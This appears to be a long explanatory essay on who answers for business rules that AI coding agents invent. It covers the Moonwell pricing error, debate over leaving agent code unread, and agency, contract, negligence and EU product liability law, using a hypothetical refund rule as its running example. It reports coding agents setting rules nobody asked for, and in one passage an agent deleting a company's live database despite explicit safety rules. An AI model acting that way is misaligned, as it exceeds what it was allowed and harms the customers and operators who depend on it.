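The person in charge of the merge sees an approved change and a button to merge it, and nothing prompts them to ask who set the refund terms. Some organisations add a further vote. One is Moonwell, a set of blockchain programs through which people borrow against cryptocurrency. In February 2026, a faulty change passed all of Moonwell's approvals.

Many borrowers had pledged cbETH as collateral, a token worth about 1.12 units of the currency ether. To price it in dollars, the software had to multiply that ratio by the dollar price of ether. A change that took effect on 15 February left out the multiplication, so the software valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. The loans then looked almost unsecured, and Moonwell's rules let outsiders repay such debts and take the collateral. Automated traders did so, paying about a dollar per token. Borrowers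 lost 1,096 cbETH, and the protocol was left with $1.78 million in bad debt. Its risk manager cut the borrowing limit within four minutes, but correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period of five days.

Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to pull request 578, which a core contributor known as "anajuliabit" submitted with Claude Opus 4.6 named as co-author. According to Rekt's anonymous article *Moonwell*, GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Unnamed human reviewers then approved the change, and 99.1% of the votes cast were in favour.

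These accounts do not establish who wrote the faulty price setting. The credit line shows only that Claude contributed to the change. Rekt attributes the error to the AI, but its list of Claude's contributions does not include the price setting. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism and said that a senior developer could have made the same mistake.

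Rekt's list includes a test that the price is greater than zero, which $1.12 would pass. No test checked whether the price was plausible, although two other pricing failures the previous autumn had left Moonwell with $1.7 million and $3.7 million in bad debt.

Everyone involved wanted the market price, so this was a miscoding rather than a filled gap. That should have made it easier to catch than the cottage company's rule, because anyone could have compared $1.12 with the public price of cbETH.

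### The case for leaving code unread

Some experienced programmers conclude that people should stop reading agents' code. Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, an influential book on writing readable programs, announced on 23 July 2026 that he no longer read any of it. He argued that reading it all would lose the productivity gained from using agents. He relied instead on what he called "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests, quality metrics and measures of how much code the tests cover. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing agents to compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions that programmers do not review either.

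The post divided programmers. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by a developer who started in 1981 and sides with Martin, describes one camp that insists on reading every line and another that considers reading code bad practice. *Agentic Code Quality* (2026) takes a middle position, and its author still reads code but deliberately chooses where constraints are enough. Willison (2026) relayed the point that looking over every line was never the most effective way to validate a change.

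Martin's argument is serious for ordinary bugs but weaker for invented rules. A compiler translates instructions that somebody wrote, but nobody's instructions included the 14-day limit. Mutation testing, one of his constraints, makes small changes to the code to see whether a test fails. If it changed the 14 to a 15, a thorough test written by the agent would fail, and the invented rule would count as well tested.

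*I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (Bouchery, 2026) describes a process that handles this better. Bouchery also leaves the code unread but relies on a detailed specification, and compares an agent to a subcontractor who fills every gap by guessing. Before coding, the agent derives test cases from the specification in ordinary language, with as many edge cases as it can find. The list could include "A customer who cancels 13 days ahead receives half," which the head of sales could understand without knowing how to program, though somebody would still have to show it to them.

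Martin later retreated in part, though how far is unclear. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes a 19 August post in which Martin described hard, focused work with agents "even though I barely look at the code". By October, *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reported that he had backed away from using a harness, the apparatus around the agents, though that does not mean he had resumed reading code.

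### Whether the approver is to blame

If an invented rule does harm, the approver's name is on the record. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on such a person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

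One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred the level from another tank and got it wrong. They shut off pumps that should have stayed on, and newspapers blamed human error. An approver who relies on "refund handling" and a row of green ticks also has poor indicators, but unlike the operators, the approver can open the code and look.

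Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and she does not claim that every accident follows this pattern. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer, not the technicians. The facts had emerged slowly, and investigators had found the software error by the time the press reported them. An invented refund rule would probably also emerge slowly, through complaints, which would give a company time to look beyond the approver if it wants to.

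Romanchuk and Bondar describe a different outcome, in which nobody can properly answer for a decision. They define a responsibility vacuum for a decision *D* as follows, where *E* is any person or system:

*Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))*

Romanchuk and Bondar describe a decision that takes effect although nobody had both the formal authority to make it and the capacity to understand it in the time available. They expect this when agents produce changes much faster than people can verify them. Approval then becomes "ritual review", in which the reviewer still signs off on changes but no longer understands them. If one reviewer had to fit the 164 pull requests that a developer submitted in three days into the three hours a week that Dorner and colleagues report, each would get about 66 seconds. That is an extreme case, and Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements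 to support their argument. Agarwal and colleagues found that human review increased, which is some evidence against it. Romanchuk and Bondar could answer that a recorded approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood the change, which also limits what the record can prove later.

The model treats the code change as the decision, *D*. At the cottage company, a programmer with a free afternoon could understand every line of the cancellation page and have full authority to approve it, so under the formula there is no vacuum. But if *D* is the refund policy, the programmer has no authority over it, and the head of sales, who does, never saw it. A similar vacuum can therefore arise without any rush, and slowing the agents down would not fix it.

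One objection to both theories is that a reviewer who approves unread code has chosen to do so. It is a strong objection in the case of someone like Martin, who sets his own methods and explains them in public. Romanchuk and Bondar also overstate the case when they call reliance on automated signals a "structural necessity" once the volume is high enough. Their own first option is to limit the volume, so somebody does have a choice. In many companies, though, that person is the manager who sets the deadlines and the number of agents. A reviewer who can refuse a change without penalty should answer for approving it unread, but if refusing would mean missing a target, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set it.

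The reply does not apply to a reviewer who read everything and mistook the 14-day limit for company policy. That reviewer may have been too trusting, but did not choose to approve unread code or an invented rule. More reading alone would not have prevented the mistake, because someone also needed to show the rule itself to its owner.

Seemann accepts much of the case for using code that no human has read, agreeing that human review was never foolproof and that an AI process only has to do better than people. But some errors will remain, and Seemann doubts that courts will care how the software was made. Seemann imagines a trial in which a developer blames the AI. The judge replies that the developer signed off on the release, and that a court can sentence a person but cannot imprison a language model. Seemann does not call this fair, and expects people to take the risk anyway, comparing the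 situation to Denmark's approval of Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026, on condition that the human behind the wheel remains responsible. A driver can watch the road for danger, but a developer who approves a cancellation page may have no way of knowing that its refund terms are wrong.

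## Whose act an invented rule is in law

A cottage customer who gets back €200 of a €400 payment would have to claim against the company, and will probably never learn which developer approved the code. Lawyers decide whether one party's act counts as another's mainly through agency law, which judges developed for people. Agency law fits coding agents badly, but this rarely helps the company, because other rules make the half refund the company's own act. Cases are harder when the claim depends on what somebody knew or intended.

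### How one person's acts bind another

In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or a company. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, sets out the US rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). Courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not legislation. *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang's essay on hiring software, breaks the Restatement's definition of agency into four elements: the principal agrees that the agent should act, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has a right of control, and the agent agrees or simply does the work.

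Suppose the cottage company employed a clerk to handle cancellations. The clerk has actual authority to do whatever the clerk reasonably believes the company wants, based on the company's words and actions. Apparent authority depends on what the customer reasonably believes. If the company puts the clerk at its front desk, and a customer reasonably concludes from this that the clerk can promise a full refund, the promise binds the company even if the company had privately forbidden it.

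When the company learns of an unauthorised promise and accepts it, the law calls this ratification and treats the promise as authorised from the start. Under the rule of imputed knowledge, the law also treats the company as knowing what its agents know, if the information matters to their duties. A complaint that reaches the clerk therefore counts as reaching the company, even if the clerk never passes it on.

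### Software as an instrument of its user

Under section 1.04 of the Restatement and its commentary, an agent must be a legal person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe duties. Companies qualify, but computer programs do not, and the commentary describes them as instruments of the people who use them. A coding agent, despite its name, therefore has no legal authority to exceed, so the company cannot disown the half refund as it might disown a promise that a clerk had no authority to make.

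US legislation on electronic transactions reaches a similar result. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or responds to transactions without a person reviewing them. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or what terms they agreed to. The drafters explained that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts contracts made through electronic agents if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

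In the cottage example, the electronic agent is the cancellation page, not the coding agent, which finished its work before the first customer cancelled. Under these statutes, it makes no difference to the customer whether a person or an AI wrote the page.

An English court took a similar approach in a 2007 case about insurance software, which the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Brokers entered a customer's details, and the software calculated a price and issued a policy. The policy bound the insurer even if the insurer did not yet know about it. Those insurers had agreed the acceptance criteria in advance, whereas nobody at the cottage company agreed the 14-day limit. But the court also relied on the fact that the insurers had invited brokers to make contracts through the software. The cottage company has likewise invited customers to cancel through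 its page, and they cannot tell which of the page's conditions the head of sales has read.

### What the company owes its customers

The best-known case about an automated refund policy comes from Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the refund.

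In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The award was the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fares. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

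Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a "separate legal entity", when it was just part of the airline's website. The phrase is the tribunal's paraphrase, although some writers, including Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*, present it as the airline's own words.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes it as an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so the case does not establish that AI was involved. This helps in applying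 the case to the refund rule, because the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on how the software came to be wrong.

How much the cottage company owes depends largely on what its customers saw before they paid. If the website showed the sliding scale at booking, the half refund is probably a term of the contract, subject to consumer protection law, even if nobody at the company had read it. If the booking terms promised a full refund, the company owes the other €200, even though nobody there chose the rule, because breach of contract does not normally require fault. If the page said only that customers could cancel and get their money back, a customer who booked because of that statement could argue much as Moffatt did.

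But a company can be responsible for a rule without being entitled to enforce it. If the website mentioned no refund terms, customers never agreed to the 14-day limit, and a court would decide what they are owed under ordinary contract and consumer law. The company could therefore be bound by an invented rule that favours customers, yet be unable to enforce one that works against them.

A customer who saw the sliding scale would also find Moffatt's argument harder to use. Air Canada's chatbot misstated an existing policy. The cottage company had no policy to misstate, so a page that accurately displays the invented scale would not be a misrepresentation. The customer would have to argue instead that the terms were unfair.

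### When the law asks what the programmer knew

Contract claims like these seldom require proof of what the company was thinking, but the dispute in Quoine did. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also traded on it. In April 2017, after it changed some passwords, its trading program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, and the number of orders on its platform fell. The platform then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

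That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few orders to calculate one. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid for unilateral mistake. At common law this defence requires one party to be mistaken about a term and the other to know of the mistake. Singapore also recognises a version in equity, which requires only that the other party behaved unconscionably and should have known of the mistake. But no human on either side knew of the trades as they happened.

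The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer because the software was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input, so its behaviour reflected the programmer's choices. The judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and whether the programmer had set out to exploit such a mistake. Knowledge acquired at any time up to the making of the contract would count.

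Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written almost all of the software, explained that the program needed a price to work from when the market was empty. The fallback also protected B2C2 if a trade went through at that price. The court accepted that Boonen had not planned to profit from anyone's mistake. It also held that the two customers had been mistaken about how the platform would operate, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost a separate claim for breach of trust.

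Boonen's fallback price was a business rule in the same sense as the 14-day limit. Boonen had a reason for it and could give evidence in court. If a coding agent had written it, the judges would have had to apply their method to a model that had no legally recognised state of mind and whose session had ended.

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state counts when an unpredictable AI makes the contract itself. In the cottage company's slightly different case, the programmer was an AI, but the cancellation page it wrote is as predictable as B2C2's software. A customer who cancels 13 days ahead always gets half back.

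None of the people involved is an easy substitute. The product manager who wrote the ticket didn't know about the 14 days. The developer who approved the code may have seen the number without thinking about what customers would expect. The session log might note that most customers will assume a full refund, and a claimant would want to treat this as the programmer's knowledge. But no person at the company had that thought, and the law imputes knowledge only from agents who are legal persons.

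Quoine offers a partial solution, since the court also counted what "the person running the algorithm" had learned before the contract. If constructive knowledge is enough, a judge can ask what a reasonable person in the company's position would have known. A company that never looked at the code is better placed when a claim or defence requires actual knowledge. The exception, which the court calls "Nelsonian knowledge", covers those who shut their eyes to the obvious, but an unread line of refund code may not be obvious.

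### Keeping the rule after learning of it

Suppose the head of sales hears about the sliding scale in March, after a complaint, finds it sensible and leaves it in place. Strictly speaking, the company has not ratified anything the coding agent did, because ratification applies to the acts of someone who acted, or claimed to act, as another's agent. A customer does not need the company to ratify the rule, because the company has been answerable for the half refund since the first cancellation.

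Ratification fits the developer better. The developer is a person and the company's agent, who had no authority to set refund terms but put them into effect by approving the pull request. If the company learns of this and still keeps both the terms and the money, it has arguably ratified the developer's act.

Under the Restatement, ratification does not bind a person who lacked material facts and was unaware of lacking them. If the head of sales knows about the half refund but has never heard of the hold on third claims, accepting the refund does not ratify the hold. A company that chooses not to read its agents' code is in a weaker position, because it knows it lacks facts. Ratification must also cover the whole act, so the company could not adopt the half refunds and disown the full refunds that the same scale gives to people who cancel earlier.

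The company may legally know about the rule before the head of sales does. Handling complaints is the support team's job, so what it learns from a complaint about a half refund would normally count as the company's knowledge. What the developer saw in the code is less certain to count, because the developer's duties might not include refund policy.

Once the head of sales has accepted the scale, it is no longer an invented rule, because someone at the company has chosen it. But accepting it in March does not remove claims that customers already had in February.

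### A vendor as the employer's agent

The company that supplies the software can sometimes be an agent too. In the leading US case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, instead of the employers that used it. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

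US laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a federal judge in the Northern District of California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. On Mobley's account, employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting applicants to Workday, whose software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

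The judge also posed a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know for a claim of intentional discrimination to succeed. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. The order treats handing a task to an "automated agent" no differently from handing it to a human one, but this does not make software a legal agent, since the agent in the case is Workday, a company.

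One objection is that agency requires control, and employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that the Restatement requires only a right of control, even if the principal rarely uses it. Employers keep that right because they can switch features off, audit results, override a rejection or end the contract. Chang also argues that the theory still holds even though the federal government withdrew its AI hiring guidance in January 2025, because the theory is based on the wording of the statute and the common law.

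The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. The 2024 order dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those based on the software's unequal effects. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe an order of 22 June 2026 that let claims under California law proceed as well. Under that law, an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

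According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up the collective and not to let the discrimination claims proceed as a class action. The company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of those who joined. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

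A coding agent could also invent a hiring rule. Suppose the cottage company asks for a page that shortlists applicants for cleaning jobs, and the agent adds a rule rejecting anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. The page applies the rule by rote, but the employer never set it, so the case does not fully fit either of the judge's two descriptions.

Chang would separate vendors that take a substantive part in hiring decisions from those that merely supply a tool, such as a database without a scoring feature. The coding tool's provider does more than a database vendor, because its product supplied the criterion. But the claim against it looks weaker than the one against Workday, because it does not receive the applications or run the page, and may not know the page exists. The Workday case would help a cottage customer even less, because the case relies on employment statutes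 that expressly cover agents.

### "Nobody here chose it"

Google's defence in a recent German case resembled the cottage company's best excuse. Its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. Nobody at Google had chosen those statements, but on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating them. Each violation could cost up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

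Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains the court's reasoning. German law treats an ordinary search engine as a conduit for other people's content, liable only once someone has notified it of an obvious infringement. The court held that an AI Overview combines its sources into a new text rather than just listing them, and can include assertions found in none of them. It found that Google had made this content its own because it had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. The court also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves.

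The ruling is an interim injunction. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider the question first in a related case from Hamm.

The refund rule resembles an overview in that the half refund appears in none of the sources the agent was given. The cottage company does not control the coding agent's algorithms as Google controls its own, but it does control the cancellation page and could change the 14 to a 7 in minutes. If control decides the question, the page is the company's own. But the Munich court was ordering Google to stop, and German law does not generally require proof of fault for such an order. A claim for damages could still depend on how careful the company had been.

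In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code has imposed this rule since 1 January 2026. The defendant may still present other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was at fault.

The law's effect is narrow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant successfully using the autonomy defence. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. Business groups opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system. The final text partly addresses this by listing what remains admissible. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* stresses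 that the law does not create strict liability (liability without fault). The law does cover everyone from a model's developer to the business that deploys it. According to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026), Connecticut has gone further on employment with a law, in force since October, that bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

Section 1714.46 does not specify whether it covers ordinary code that an AI wrote earlier. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The cancellation page only compares dates and infers nothing, so on its own it is not AI. But the coding agent fits the definition, and the company used it. If a customer alleges that the agent caused the loss by inventing the half refund, the section appears to apply, because its wording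 does not require the AI to be running when the harm occurs.

A customer might instead complain only about the refund and never mention AI. The company could then argue that nobody had alleged that an AI caused harm. That argument would be hard to combine with a defence that blames the coding agent, because the company would then be making that allegation itself. The section does not specify who has to make the allegation.

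The defence would be weak even without the statute, because a developer approved the code and somebody merged it, so the agent did not put the rule into effect autonomously. The company would do better to argue that the rule was unforeseeable, which section 1714.46 allows. It might persuade a court that nobody could have predicted the hold on third claims. But anyone who asks for a refund page without stating an amount can foresee that the agent will have to choose the amount.

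Federal regulators may take a similar view. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, promised at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. These remarks express his attitude and are not law.

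They also describe only some failures. Brinsa gives the example of a Cursor coding agent at the software company PocketOS that found a credential allowing it to delete the company's live database, and did so despite explicit safety rules. The half refund is another exception, though a less conspicuous one, as nobody had told the agent to halve anything.

### Agent, tool or objective standard

Writers on AI liability disagree more about the terms on which the deploying organisation should be liable than about whether it should be. Schneier, a security technologist, wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired human writers would be liable for their mistakes, and Schneier argues that excusing it when it uses AI would reward it for replacing them. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work even when they have supervised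 them carefully. If the law applied the analogy in full, the cottage company could not escape liability by showing that it had chosen a reputable tool and reviewed the code.

The analogy would also bring in agency law's exceptions. A principal can sometimes avoid liability because an agent exceeded its authority or was an independent contractor. Companies would have an incentive to give their coding agents narrow instructions and then deny responsibility for whatever went beyond them.

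The tool theory, which underlies the Restatement and the electronic transactions statutes, rules out that excuse. The Moffatt decision and Ferguson's remarks are also consistent with it. The theory works well for contracts, where the company is bound by what its page does. But in a negligence claim, it focuses on how carefully the company used the tool. If the company used it sensibly, a customer might recover nothing where a careless employee would have made the company liable.

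The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a third approach in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should apply objective standards to the programs and to the people who use them. The law could presume an intent to cause the foreseeable results of an action, or it could require reasonable care. They also argue that nobody should be held to a lower standard of care for using an AI in place of a person.

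This would avoid the search for a programmer's state of mind that makes Quoine so hard to apply. A court would ask whether a reasonable business would have adopted the refund rule, or released the page without checking what it refunded. The approach fits less well with wrongs such as fraud, which the law defines by what someone actually intended. Presuming intent in those cases could hold a company liable for an intention that no one had.

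For most invented rules, the objective standard seems the most workable of the three, because a court could apply it using ordinary records. It could check whether the ticket stated an amount, what the pull request disclosed, and whether anyone asked the head of sales. If the pull request had disclosed the half refund, a company that merged it without asking would struggle to show it had taken reasonable care.

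## Who pays when the rule is a software defect

Courts may judge software by the care that went into it, by whether it does what the buyer ordered, or by whether it does what its users could expect. The cottage company's refund page runs exactly as written, but it pays only €200 to a customer who expected €400. Whether that counts as a defect, and who has to pay, depends on the kind of claim.

### When working code is defective

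Programmers usually call software defective when it departs from its specification. A miscoded rule is clearly a defect, but a rule the agent invented to fill a gap in the specification is harder to classify. The company could argue that the ticket meant a full refund, and whoever supplied the software could answer that many holiday firms keep part of the price after a late cancellation.

When the specification doesn't cover a rule, the rule can be judged by what users expect. Few people who have booked a holiday cottage before would be surprised by a sliding scale, but most would be surprised if a third refund went on hold and nobody could release it. By this standard, one rule the agent invented could be acceptable and another on the same page defective.

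Reasonable care is about people's conduct, so applying that standard can lead to yet another result. A company that shows the conditions to its head of sales has taken care even if that person then chooses badly, while one that releases the page unread has taken little, even if the refund terms happen to be fair. Liability in contract depends mostly on the agreement and what the buyer could expect from it. In negligence it depends on care, and in product liability on expectations about safety.

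### Contract and warranty

The customer's simplest claim is for breach of contract against the company that took the booking, since it does not require proof of carelessness. But few people will go to court over €200. Small-claims tribunals, such as the one that heard Moffatt's case, reduce the cost. So do representative actions, in which a consumer organisation sues on behalf of many people.

A warranty is a promise about the quality of what someone supplies, and it matters most between the cottage company and whoever provided its software. Some warranties are express, such as a promise that the software will match its specification. The law implies others unless the contract validly excludes them. A common implied warranty is that the thing supplied will suit a purpose the buyer has made known, provided the buyer relies on the seller's skill. Legal systems differ on how far this extends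 to software.

That implied warranty fits fairly well when the supplier has filled a gap in the request, because a buyer who sends a one-line request is relying on the supplier to decide the rest. But contracts between businesses often exclude it. The buyer then has only the express promise that the software will match the specification, which is little help with a question the specification left open.

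### Negligence and purely financial loss

A negligence claim needs no contract, so the customer could in theory sue the developer, an outside supplier or the tool provider as well as the cottage company. The customer must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a loss. Releasing a refund page without checking how much it refunds looks careless. The bigger problem for the customer is that the missing €200 is a pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without any injury to a person or damage to property.

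US courts apply an economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses through negligence or strict product liability, so they have to rely on whatever rights a contract gives them. The rule varies by state, and many states recognise exceptions, including one for negligent misrepresentation. English and German law also restrict these claims, while French law has no general bar. Moffatt's award against Air Canada was also for purely financial loss, but it rested on a misleading statement, and an accurate refund page contains no such statement.

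Courts usually defend the rule on two grounds. Parties to a contract can decide in advance who bears a risk and adjust the price to match. And without a limit, one careless error could make a defendant liable to a vast number of people. The contract argument makes sense for the cottage company and its supplier. It is weaker for a customer who has never heard of the tool provider, though that customer does have a contract with the cottage company.

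The rule is harshest on people who have no contract with anyone involved. If an invented rule rejects an applicant for a cleaning job because of a gap in employment, the applicant may have lost wages but would need an employment statute or similar law to claim them. California's section 1714.46 would not help much, because it removes a defence without creating a new claim.

### What the European directive covers

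Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces EU rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether installed or used through the cloud. A business that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the cottage company would be the manufacturer of a booking site it built itself.

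The preamble adds that information, such as "the mere source code of software", is not a product. The directive would therefore cover the page that runs the refund code, but not the source code in the company's repository. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that the test concerns what the public at large can expect, and that fitness for use is not the measure. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning. The directive then limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

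- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes

Only individuals can be injured persons under the directive, so a company cannot claim for its own losses. Individuals can also recover financial losses that follow from listed damage, such as lost income after an injury. But under the preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not trigger liability by themselves.

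The half refund fails both tests because it makes nobody unsafe and causes none of the listed damage. A hiring or credit rule that discriminates by sex would also be excluded, however serious its effects, unless it caused some of the listed damage.

Product liability law could cover harm from other invented rules. Suppose the cottage company asks an agent to "turn off the heating in empty cottages", and the agent treats a cottage as empty whenever the booking system shows no guest. A family that has extended its stay by phone loses its heating in January, and a child falls ill. The illness is a personal injury, and a court could well find that the public expects heating controls to be safer. Or suppose the agent deletes inactive accounts after 90 days, along with the holiday photos that guests stored there. The guests could claim for destroyed data, although they would have no financial loss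 if they could restore the photos free of charge.

The heating software may also be older than the directive. The new rules would still apply if the agent substantially modified it in an update after 8 December 2026. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a substantial modification is generally a change to the product's original performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee and that creates or increases a hazard. Switching off the heat in occupied cottages might qualify, but a new refund scale would not.

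Both the directive and the US economic loss rule exclude the missing €200 from product liability claims. The directive limits only claims brought under it and leaves rights in contract and on other grounds in national law intact, while the US rule also limits negligence claims. The directive treats the loss of private data as damage, but US courts have disagreed about whether lost data is damaged property.

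### Proving that software was unsafe

The family in the cold cottage would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because they would know very little about the company's software, the directive lets them ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. They must first present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. According to the preamble, the disclosure can include documents that the company has to create by compiling what it holds. The company might therefore have to explain how its agent's heating rule works, even if nobody there had ever read it.

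The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. Heating that shuts off on schedule is less obviously a malfunction, because it is following its code.

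A further presumption covers technically or scientifically complex cases. It applies if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, but shows that what they are trying to prove is at least likely. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

This help may matter less for invented rules than for products that contain a machine-learning model. The heating rule is a condition in ordinary code. Once the company has disclosed it, an expert could probably find the fault in an afternoon, so the family would struggle to show excessive difficulty.

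Not knowing about the rule is also a weak defence for the company. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew, and anyone who opened the file could have discovered this rule. The company also cannot reduce what it owes the family by showing that the tool provider contributed to the damage.

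### How many countries have adopted it

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their national laws, and several seem likely to be late. Around August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve other countries had drafted legislation, and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

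The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, later passed the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989, and the new law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The vote took place on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Nicolas expects courts will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

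In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. The national versions will also differ somewhat, although the directive is meant to harmonise them fully. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the presumption for complex cases, so a family in Sweden might have to show only that proof was difficult. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this, and courts may have to decide.

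### The refund bill for 1,200 customers

Suppose 1,200 customers each paid €400, cancelled between 7 and 13 days in advance and got €200 back. Together they are €240,000 short. The table shows how much each route could recover if the cottage company built the page itself.

| Route | What customers must prove | How much of the €240,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The terms promised a full refund, and they received half | All of it |
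| Negligent misrepresentation | A careless and misleading statement, on which they relied to their cost | The losses of those who relied on it |
| Ordinary negligence | A duty of care, carelessness and a resulting loss | Probably nothing where the law bars purely financial claims |
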